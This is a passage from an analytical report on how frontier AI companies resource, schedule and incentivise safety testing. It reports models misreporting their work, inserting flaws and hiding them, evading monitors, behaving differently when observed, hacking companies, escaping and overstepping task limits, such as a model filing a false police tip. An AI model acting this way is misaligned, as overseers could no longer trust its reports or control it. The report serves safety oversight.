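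The effect of a bonus scheme depends on what it rewards. Executives who earn more when tests find fewer problems have a reason to want easier tests. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* suggests bonuses for complying with the company's safety rules and penalties for breaking them. This is safer because staff who follow the procedure keep their bonuses even when a result is bad. But it rewards the parts of the work that fit on a checklist, and practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed already feared that their work was turning into box-ticking.

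A company can instead reward testers for finding problems. A few of the organisations in the study by Rakova and colleagues rewarded risk-taking for the public good and investigated possible problems internally. Interviewees liked these practices, but nobody measured the results. Paying for each problem found would reward testers more for ten trivial faults than for one serious one. To avoid this, a company could secretly plant known dangerous behaviours in a test version of a model and judge testers by how many they find. Their rating would depend on how well they search, and they would gain nothing by keeping quiet about a real danger.

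### Reporting channels

A tester whose manager ignores a result needs somewhere else to take it. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous line that the same team manages. It forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating a colleague, and lets staff go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The policy fills two gaps in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Stelling and colleagues had scored at 25% for speak-up culture because it guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

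OpenAI handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. Misconduct includes intentional breaches of its AI safety policies. Investigators gather documents, interview the people involved and normally give the person who reported it an update within 30 days. With a safety concern, such as an inadequate safeguard, Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, but under the policy this review is not a formal investigation.

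The procedure for raising safety concerns may be enough for a tester whose result is stuck with a manager, because it gets the result to a decision-maker. It offers little to a tester who thinks the decision-maker saw the result and made the wrong choice. The line between this procedure and the one for misconduct is also unclear. The policy lists non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of company safety policy as misconduct. A skipped test may therefore lead to a formal investigation only if it looks deliberate, and the person reporting it will often be unable to show that it was.

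Anthropic has a separate channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It seems to be open to outside evaluation organisations as well as employees, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who report problems at AI companies. This is useful because an outside tester may spot a breach that employees have stopped noticing.

Other companies offer less, at least on paper. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies. Three received 10 for explicitly protecting people who report breaches of safety frameworks, and the other five received zero. All eight received zero in the category for training staff and managers in how the whistleblowing system works. Some zeros may reflect secrecy, since OpenAI was for a long time the only major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

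An internal whistleblowing policy doesn't change the incentives of employees who don't know it exists. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* reports that most insiders at frontier AI companies did not know whether their employer had one. Insiders also have reasons to distrust these policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI could dismiss most of its staff at will, which might cost them large future payouts, and that reports under its 2024 policy went through the legal team that would also defend the company.

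AIWI warns that reporting a problem internally may itself be risky, citing research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. But that figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier than going outside, because most people try internal channels first. The named whistleblowers in all six cases AIWI examined had done so. If 95% of whistleblowers start inside the company, they will make up about 95% of retaliation cases even if internal reporting is no riskier than going outside.

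Better figures would help settle this. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wants companies to publish how often staff use their channels and what happens afterwards. OpenAI had not committed to doing so when Transformer wrote about the issue in late 2025. One AI company, which Koch did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter in response to its campaign for openness.

### Agreements not to criticise

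A tester who has tried every internal channel can still resign and explain why in public. Until 2024, however, departing OpenAI employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to criticise the company, or lose their vested equity, as The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* recounts. Vested equity is shares that an employee has already earned, so the terms put years of past pay at risk. They also weakened the position of people who stayed, because a threat to resign and speak out has little effect if speaking out would cost someone most of their savings.

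The terms became public in May 2024, and OpenAI dropped them. That July, insiders complained that its non-disclosure agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever barred such reports, and in October it published its policy on raising concerns. US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to ask how the company protected whistleblowers.

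Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. Anthropic had kept some non-disparagement agreements confidential, but it now allowed everyone who had signed one to say so. It also promised not to enforce the agreements against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns about the company. That frees former testers to speak about a result they think Anthropic ignored, though the promise does not cover criticism on other subjects.

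OpenAI's reversal removed a large penalty for speaking out, but staff who do so can still lose future pay or find it harder to get another job in a small industry. Without figures on how many concerns staff raise, outsiders can't tell whether the reversal led them to raise more.

### The incentive not to look

Protecting people who find problems does little good if the company would rather they didn't look. For example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of being hazardous, and a test catches 80% of hazards with no false alarms. If the test finds a hazard, the company must delay the launch, which costs it 20. If the company releases a hazardous model, it has a 10% chance of an accident that investigators trace to it, which costs it 50.

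- **Without the test**, the expected cost is 0.10 × 0.10 × 50 = 0.5.
- **With the test**, the expected cost is 0.08 × 20 for the delays, plus 0.02 × 0.10 × 50 for the hazards that the test misses, or 1.7 in total.

The company loses 1.2 by testing, even before counting the cost of the test itself. A harsher response to bad results strengthens the incentive not to test. If the company lost 40 from the delay instead of 20, it would lose 3.3 by testing. GovAI saw a similar incentive in Anthropic's old commitment to pause.

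A regulator or court could instead punish companies that cause an accident without having tested. If such an accident cost the company 200, releasing without a test would have an expected cost of 2.0, and the company would prefer to test, at an expected cost of 1.7. But a token test that caught only 10% of hazards would have an expected cost of just 0.65, because it would rarely delay a launch and would still protect the company from the higher penalty. The penalty therefore works only if someone competent also judges the quality of the test.

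Reducing the loss from acting on a bad result avoids this problem. If the company has safeguards nearly ready, as Anthropic did before Claude Opus 4, it might lose 4 instead of 20 after a bad result. The loss from testing is then 0.42, slightly less than the 0.5 from not testing. The price of the test could still outweigh this small difference, but the company no longer has a strong reason to avoid finding out.

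Monitoring an AI system after launch is often optional, and many organisations don't do it. Williams and Scurrell cite research that fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small firms, actively monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, drift and misuse. Most of these organisations are not frontier developers, and some may be held back more by a lack of money or skill than by unwillingness.

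*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) warns that employees may become less willing to describe failures when the company keeps a lasting record with their names attached. The company could keep these records out of performance reviews, or remove the names. But removing the names makes it harder to ask those involved what happened, or to notice that the same manager has ignored three warnings.

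Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors", legal protections for safety researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. If these protections also covered a company's own findings, the company would have less reason to avoid looking for dangers. But it could then find a danger, report it and launch anyway, so the protection would have to lapse if the company didn't fix the problem or at least restrict the model within a set time.

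## How long tests get and when they are run

Even a company that wants to find dangers has to give its testers enough time and bring them in while someone can act on what they find. It can do one without the other, for example by running a six-month test that starts too late, on launch day, or by checking a model before staff may use it but allowing only one day.

### Early tests and late tests

Weidinger and colleagues treat the choice of when to test a model as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's effects best once it is finished and in wide use, but by then can do little to change it. Evaluators who test a half-trained model can still get its training changed, but they have to guess from rough signals what harm the finished model might do. After release they can measure real harm, including harm from combinations of model and product that nobody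 expected, but by then the company is mostly left with filters and restrictions on access.

Google DeepMind responds to this dilemma by testing at several stages. Testing during training first requires research into which measurements of an unfinished model predict later harm. When a model is ready, the company launches some products gradually, starting with trusted testers, and may run separate tests for a country or language before it enters a new market. A gradual launch eases the dilemma by letting evaluators learn from real use while the model has few users, but only if the company can still withdraw the model.

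An early signal can be useful even when it is too vague for a release decision. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable, so it added a new check before staff could use the model widely.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the work, reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave its testers. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said one tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

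A person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. A test lasting a few days would have missed them. But this is one person's recollection, and testers today might find the same abilities sooner because they have far more ready-made tests than testers had in 2022.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency argument holds for the automated part of the work. Suppose a six-month test consists of four months in which computers run tasks and two months in which people choose the tasks, read the transcripts and follow up on odd results. If automation makes the first part 20 times faster, that part takes six days, but the whole test still takes more than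 two months. To finish in a week, the company would also have to automate the reading and follow-up, or leave most of it out.

Companies now automate some of the reading of transcripts. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had an older model summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from training, and researchers then looked at the summaries and the related transcripts. It is unclear how far companies can rely on such tools. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, called the AI tools that investigators used to review agents' records after a 2026 hacking incident "super, super unreliable".

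When time is short, companies are most likely to skip the slow tests. To find out whether someone could adapt a model to help a biologist with weapons work, testers may need to build a special dataset, train the model further on it and bring in outside experts. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, for example, gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for the newer models, so outsiders could not tell how much further training would have added to the newer models' abilities. Lack of time may not be the only reason for skipping these tests, since they are also expensive and require a lot of computation.

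In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests for GPT-4o, launched that May, into a single week. According to the newspaper's sources, staff were invited to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the Preparedness team conceded that the schedule was not the best way to do the tests, but said the week had been enough to complete them. OpenAI denied cutting corners, and nobody has shown that the tests missed a catastrophic danger in GPT-4o. The early invitations are more worrying than the short schedule, because they suggest that managers did not expect any test result to delay the launch.

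METR had a similar difficulty with o3. In April 2025 it said it had tested the model in a relatively short time, using only simple agent software, and it expected that more work to elicit the model's abilities would raise its scores. The result was therefore closer to a minimum estimate of the model's ability than to a full measurement.

In February 2025 Anthropic delayed a release to allow more safety tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost ready when members of the safety team warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing launches, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he told the team to take the time it needed. He called the decision painful. After nearly a week of further tests the team concluded that the model was less powerful than feared, and Anthropic released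 it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. The extra week did not change what Anthropic released, but without it staff would have had to guess whether the model was as powerful as they feared.

Outside testers get more time when no launch depends on their work. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). None of these projects tested a model for release, so they are only loosely comparable to pre-release tests,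 but they show that companies can accommodate visitors for weeks or months.

More testing time helps only when testers are short of time. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Another month of the same tests would have produced more transcripts that were just as hard to interpret.

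### Testing one version and releasing another

Testers often start before a model is finished, because waiting for the final version would leave them almost no time. They report on a checkpoint, a saved copy from partway through training. A former technical employee of OpenAI criticised this practice in the Financial Times report. OpenAI said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the models it released.

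How much the difference matters depends on what changes in the last weeks of training. When Anthropic's staff asked early versions of Mythos Preview to find security flaws in software, the model occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as if they had already been there. Anthropic saw no clear instance of this in the final version, so a report on the early version would have made the released model look worse than it was. But further training can also add an ability or make the model less likely to refuse requests, and then the early test is falsely reassuring.

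Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model and bases its conclusion on the release candidates and the trend during training. The figures in its system card come from the final snapshot unless the card says otherwise. For some tests of dangerous abilities, staff use a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Later changes to what the model refuses to do matter less for these tests, which don't depend on refusals.

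A company short of time can run the full test on an early version and a short follow-up on the version it plans to release, extending the follow-up only if the results differ by more than chance would explain. A follow-up of a few dozen tasks can catch a large change in ability, but it will usually miss rare misbehaviour. If the last weeks of training introduced a dangerous behaviour that appears in 1% of tasks, a follow-up of 100 tasks would have a 37% chance of missing it completely, and one of 300 tasks would have about a 5% chance.

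### Models at work before release

GPT-4 was tested for a long time, six months, but the public began using the model before all of that testing was done. Microsoft ran an unapproved trial in India in late 2022, months before the launch. More often, the company's own staff and software are the first to use a model.

In January 2025 METR argued that a check just before public release comes too late for several dangers that can arise before then. A thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, employees can misuse it in secret, and an AI agent working on company systems might sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. METR also pointed out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can take a model off its public servers, but the trained weights remain worth stealing even if training stops. METR still considered tests before release necessary. It asked developers to test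 for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, at the least, and to forecast a model's abilities before training it.

Most of these dangers were hypothetical at the time. But in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies during its tests, which ran without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. OpenAI had also left safeguards off in the test where its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months, Gioino reports. Chan said that models inside the companies often haven't had much safety testing, and that missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in some of the incidents, though he did not point to a specific case.

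Testers have good reason to turn safeguards off, because they want to see everything the model can do. But testing a model also means using it, so if a test gives a capable agent network access, the company needs some evidence of how the agent behaves before the main tests begin.

#### Anthropic's 24-hour window

Anthropic used to let staff work with a new model as soon as it seemed ready in tests during training. Before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour window in which only a small group could use the model. During that time, Anthropic kept it out of tools such as Claude Code, in which a model can run commands and change files. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real coding requests from staff and tried to persuade the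 model to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed the specialists' joint recommendation before lifting the restrictions.

The team found no evidence of coherent harmful goals. It did find that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor, and that the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had made up. The team recommended going ahead, and Anthropic opened the model to staff six weeks before the restricted launch.

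Testing during the window did not reveal the most concerning behaviour Anthropic saw, which emerged only during monitored internal use. Anthropic says this was because its automated tester had trouble imitating very long tasks, a small group could not reproduce the variety of work that staff would give the model, and the short deadline led testers to focus on blatant failures.

Rare misbehaviour takes many responses to find. Anthropic later found that Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its responses in internal use. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 responses from similar work to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Clearly dishonest behaviour in the earlier versions was rarer, at fewer than 1 in 500,000, and a rate of 1 in 500,000 would require about 1.5 million responses. Testers can find misbehaviour in fewer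 responses by designing situations that encourage it, but only the kinds they have already thought of.

More varied testing would therefore have helped more than a longer testing window. Anthropic plans to rehearse its tests on earlier snapshots and to run more of them in the software its staff actually use. It could also release a model to staff in stages and monitor each group's use before admitting the next. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, staff came to use the model widely and often gave it more freedom and less supervision than earlier models. Its worst behaviour came to light during this period, when it could also do the most damage inside the company.

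### Checks that do not wait for a launch

A company can also schedule tests by growth in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method that get more out of the same computation. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required tests each time effective compute grew fourfold. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase.

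If a new model uses 64 times the effective compute of the last one, a rule that requires testing at every fourfold increase means testing at 4, 16 and 64 times. Tests also come closer together when effective compute grows faster. A fourfold increase takes about seven months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and about three and a half months if it grows a hundredfold.

The rule can miss abilities that a model gains with little extra computation, for example from better tools or a short round of fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrower set of material. Both policies therefore also called for tests after three months of fine-tuning, an interval that Anthropic later doubled. A multiple of computation is also a crude guide to danger, because a harmful ability may not appear close to a checkpoint.

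Periodic risk reports are another alternative, and they can cover faults in the systems around a model, which no test of a single model would reveal. Anthropic disclosed in one such report that contractors had held conversations with its models while the filters against biological weapons were off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A setting meant only for internal use had disabled both the filters and the logging, so no reviewer would have seen a dangerous exchange. Anthropic later had a model search the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high-risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

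Periodic reports mainly reveal what earlier checks missed, after the exposure has already happened, and outside reviews of them come later still. METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on May 8, a month after Anthropic had launched the far more capable Mythos Preview. It finished reviewing the corresponding section of the August report on November 5. A company that relied only on periodic reports would often be making decisions about one model based on a review of its predecessor.

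### Four models in seven weeks

On November 18, 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) dates the start of the series to mid-October, which would make the pace even faster. To illustrate the problem, the figures below assume that the four launches were evenly spaced, about 16 days apart, and that a proper test takes four weeks. They do not describe Google's own testing.

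A single team falls behind quickly if it starts testing four weeks before the first launch and moves to each new model as soon as it finishes the last.

| Model | Launch | Test finished | Delay after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Week 0 | Week 0 | None |
| Second | Week 2.3 | Week 4 | 1.7 weeks |
| Third | Week 4.7 | Week 8 | 3.3 weeks |
| Fourth | Week 7 | Week 12 | 5 weeks |

A second team, which Google could afford, removes the delay. To finish on launch day, testing of the third model has to start in week 0.7 and testing of the fourth in week 3, so at most two tests run at once.

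The harder requirement is finishing each model four weeks before its launch. Under this schedule, the builders would have to hand over the third model before the company had released the second, and then stop changing it. If they keep improving it until the last few days, adding a third or fourth team of testers won't help, because each team will have spent four weeks testing a version that the company no longer plans to release.

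A company can save time when the models it tests are closely related. If a full test takes four weeks, fully testing four models takes sixteen weeks of work. Fully testing the most capable one and then spending a week on each of the other three takes seven. This works only if the company tests the most capable model first and the shorter tests confirm that the others are no more dangerous.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

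On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if security and alignment had not improved enough by then. No incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to make future models more capable. It had already delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*.

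Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up nearly half of it. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

Critics doubt that outsiders can check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, that the company itself decides when it is satisfied, and that it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement. Anthropic also disclosed the delay in an October filing ahead of its share sale. The critic takes the filing as evidence that something was really delayed, since false statements to investors carry legal risk. The 14-day wait will be harder to verify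 because it exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

The six-week postponement probably slows progress very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. Its model predicts that the postponement will delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of its length, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it for each new model during a period of rapid self-improvement.

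| Measure | Extra time to test a finished model | Estimated slowing of progress (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed by six weeks | None directly | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | 14 days before capabilities research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research |
| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants Congress to require | 60 to 90 days before capabilities research | About 2 months until the same point |

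These estimates have wide margins of error. They depend on a model of how AI will speed up its own development, and nobody has yet been able to check that model. The estimate for the longest wait also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

The middle column matters more to testers than the last one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" by the date when AI above a certain level of ability arrives. A company can give its testers four more weeks with a finished model while the builders start on the next, and barely slow progress. It can also stop all research for four weeks and still give testers the model only three days before launch. Anthropic's postponement comes before the next model exists, so it gives staff useful time to prepare the tests and secure the computers that will hold the weights. Whether testers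 get longer with the finished model depends on whether the launch date moves too.

The 14-day wait comes closer to securing time for tests, because it lets researchers study a model before the model helps build its successor. By comparison, Mythos Preview spent a single day under review before wide internal use. But the company still has to schedule tests during the wait, and someone has to be able to extend it if the results are bad.

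Slower progress can also help testers by keeping their results relevant for longer. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, though Mother Jones notes that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence from publication. If the estimate is right, a model now advances about as far during a four-week test as it used to in eight weeks. Returning to the earlier pace would then roughly double how long a test result stays relevant, even if testers got no extra days.

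## Compute, staff and what a test can show

Extra time helps testers only if they also have enough compute to run the tests and enough staff to read the results. If they are short of either, they will usually find fewer problems, and their report will look much like a report on a safe model.

In the earlier example of a release decision, a test that raised no alarm lowered the chance of a hazard from 10% to about 2%. If the testers have so little computing power that they catch only 20% of hazardous models instead of 80%, the same result lowers the chance only to 9%. The executive who signs off sees the same clean report and the company releases the model either way, but in the second case the decision is wrong almost four times as often.

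When evaluators lack compute or staff, the mistake they are most likely to make is calling a dangerous model safe, because a success in a capability test is hard to dispute. Researchers call this under-elicitation, a failure to bring out the model's full ability.

### How scores rise with computing power

An AI agent generates tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, as it works on a task, and each token takes computing power. Testers usually cap the tokens an agent may use on a task, which keeps tests affordable and easy to compare. Until late 2025 the cap rarely mattered much, because most models got stuck early and made no progress with extra tokens.

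The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the testing firm Irregular, reports that recent models, unlike earlier ones, could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Each time AISI doubled the budget, the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI estimates that a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a company's danger threshold.

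Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling in that example adds a little over five points. The next five points would take another 50 million tokens per task, and the five after that another 100 million. Testers can always find a reason to stop, and stopping earlier saves money and produces a lower, more reassuring score.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, extends the measurements beyond hacking:

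| Tasks | Smaller budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Effect of the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 1 million | 10 million | Performance up about 25% |
| Maths and academic questions | 1 million | 5 million | Performance up about 22% |
| Hacking, best current models | 2.5 million | 50 million | Time horizon up from about 2 hours to 14 |

The time horizon is how long a task would take a skilled person when the model succeeds at tasks of that length 80% of the time. It rises so steeply with the token cap because a cap cuts off the longest tasks first. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a cap of 10 million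 would have reported that no model could do it.

A low token cap also distorts forecasts. AISI found that, across models released over the past year, hacking ability rose about 60% more steeply when tested with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A company that used tests with the lower cap to forecast when its models would reach a dangerous threshold would predict too late a date.

More tokens don't help on every test. On a test of health advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code, although AISI notes that some of METR's results on software tasks show less benefit.

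Evaluators can tell a weak model from a weak test by checking how the score changes as the token budget grows. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. AISI saw this with Claude Mythos Preview, which was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. The institute is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra computation still lets a model solve harder tasks. An executive could ask for the same check before signing off. A flat curve shows only that more tokens would not help, but better tools or further training still might.

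Testers can also use computing power to give a model repeated attempts at a task. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 independent attempts, and a 79% chance in 30. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI counted success within 12 attempts on one set of hacking challenges, and Meta reported results for up to 30 attempts on another. The success rate over many attempts matters for an attacker who has stolen the model's weights and can keep retrying, but less for one whose first failed attempt sets off an alarm.

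### Ruling out rare failures

Many alignment tests measure how often a model misbehaves, and what they can show depends on the number of trials.

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its tasks, and each trial is independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

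Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. This rule gives the earlier figure of about 30,000 responses for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

The March paper gives a price for one trial. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At $10 a trial, the cost of a claim rises quickly:

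| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost at $10 a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $30 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | $30 billion |

A testing team with $30,000 can't show that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, however safe the model is. If the team reports that it "found no failures", an executive may conclude that there are none.

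A frontier developer can easily afford $300,000, but that pays for testing one kind of situation on one version of the model. Testing 20 situations on four versions would cost $24 million. Seeing a failure also raises the cost, because a tester who sees one needs about 47,000 trials to rule out the same failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, a rate just under 1 in 10,000 still allows almost 1,000 failures daily.

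The cost of a run varies widely with the task. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest, and a test that needs only one short answer is far cheaper. But cheap runs can miss behaviour that appears only late in a long task. For $300,000, a team can buy 30,000 runs at $10 or 5,000 longer runs at $60. The longer runs give the model more opportunity to misbehave, but if it never does, 5,000 runs rule out only rates of misbehaviour above about 1 in 1,700. Testers therefore have to trade the length of runs against their number, and a small budget tightly limits both.

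### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-documented dispute over computing power for safety work concerns OpenAI's Superalignment team. In July 2023 the company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem it had created the team to solve. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that amount.

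The team had about 25 members by the end. It got its computing power from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, but one source said the shortage of computing power had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

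Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the team's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted as a director to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. The sources also said that, without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to secure its share. If the team's computing budget depended on one person's standing, it wasn't protected, whenever the shortage began.

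OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It later told US senators that it had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company and was still upholding it. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also presented the new team as its main research bet on the problem, so the team had good reason to expect much of the computing power. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* puts the team's share at 1–2%, a second-hand figure from an investigation by The New Yorker.

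Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept its promise, because it never explained how it would count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect equal amounts each year or most of the total in the fourth year. Under the second reading, OpenAI could refuse almost every request for three years without breaking its promise.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have mattered less over time, because it covered only computing power secured by July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and gave safety research 5 units a year for four years. If the company used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use every year after that, safety research's share would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.2% in the fourth.

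Superalignment was a research team, so the refusals did not directly weaken a release test. But testers can have the same problem if they have to request chips that the teams building the models also want.

### What companies disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to publish what share of their computing power goes to safety testing. They disclose little about staff either. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked in teams focused mainly on AI safety. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, reporting "10+" staff on a team that handles immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no figures. The index's reviewers gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment, so headcount alone is a poor guide to how well a company tests.

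Companies have become more open about elicitation. In the late-2025 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute found that three of eight companies described their elicitation methods. By July 2026, five of nine did, and Meta had gone from no description to a detailed one. The EU's code of practice, which asks signatories to minimise under-elicitation, may have helped.

The survey also shows where companies chose the less resource-intensive method. OpenAI said that it tested versions of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests, rather than training the model on specific dangerous tasks to see how far its abilities could go. It argued that this fits the risk of misuse by customers, who cannot get the weights. It did do the extra training for gpt-oss, whose weights it published. The argument is sound for customers, but it doesn't cover a thief who steals the weights of GPT-5.5 and trains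 them further.

Outside testers face limits too. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta capped their usage, though at higher levels than for ordinary customers. Given AISI's results, a reader needs to know how high the caps were to interpret what those testers found.

### Someone has to read the results

A company with enough computers can run 30,000 trials quickly, but it learns nothing from them until a person or a program checks what happened.

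On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reported that the model had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive. But the instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives.

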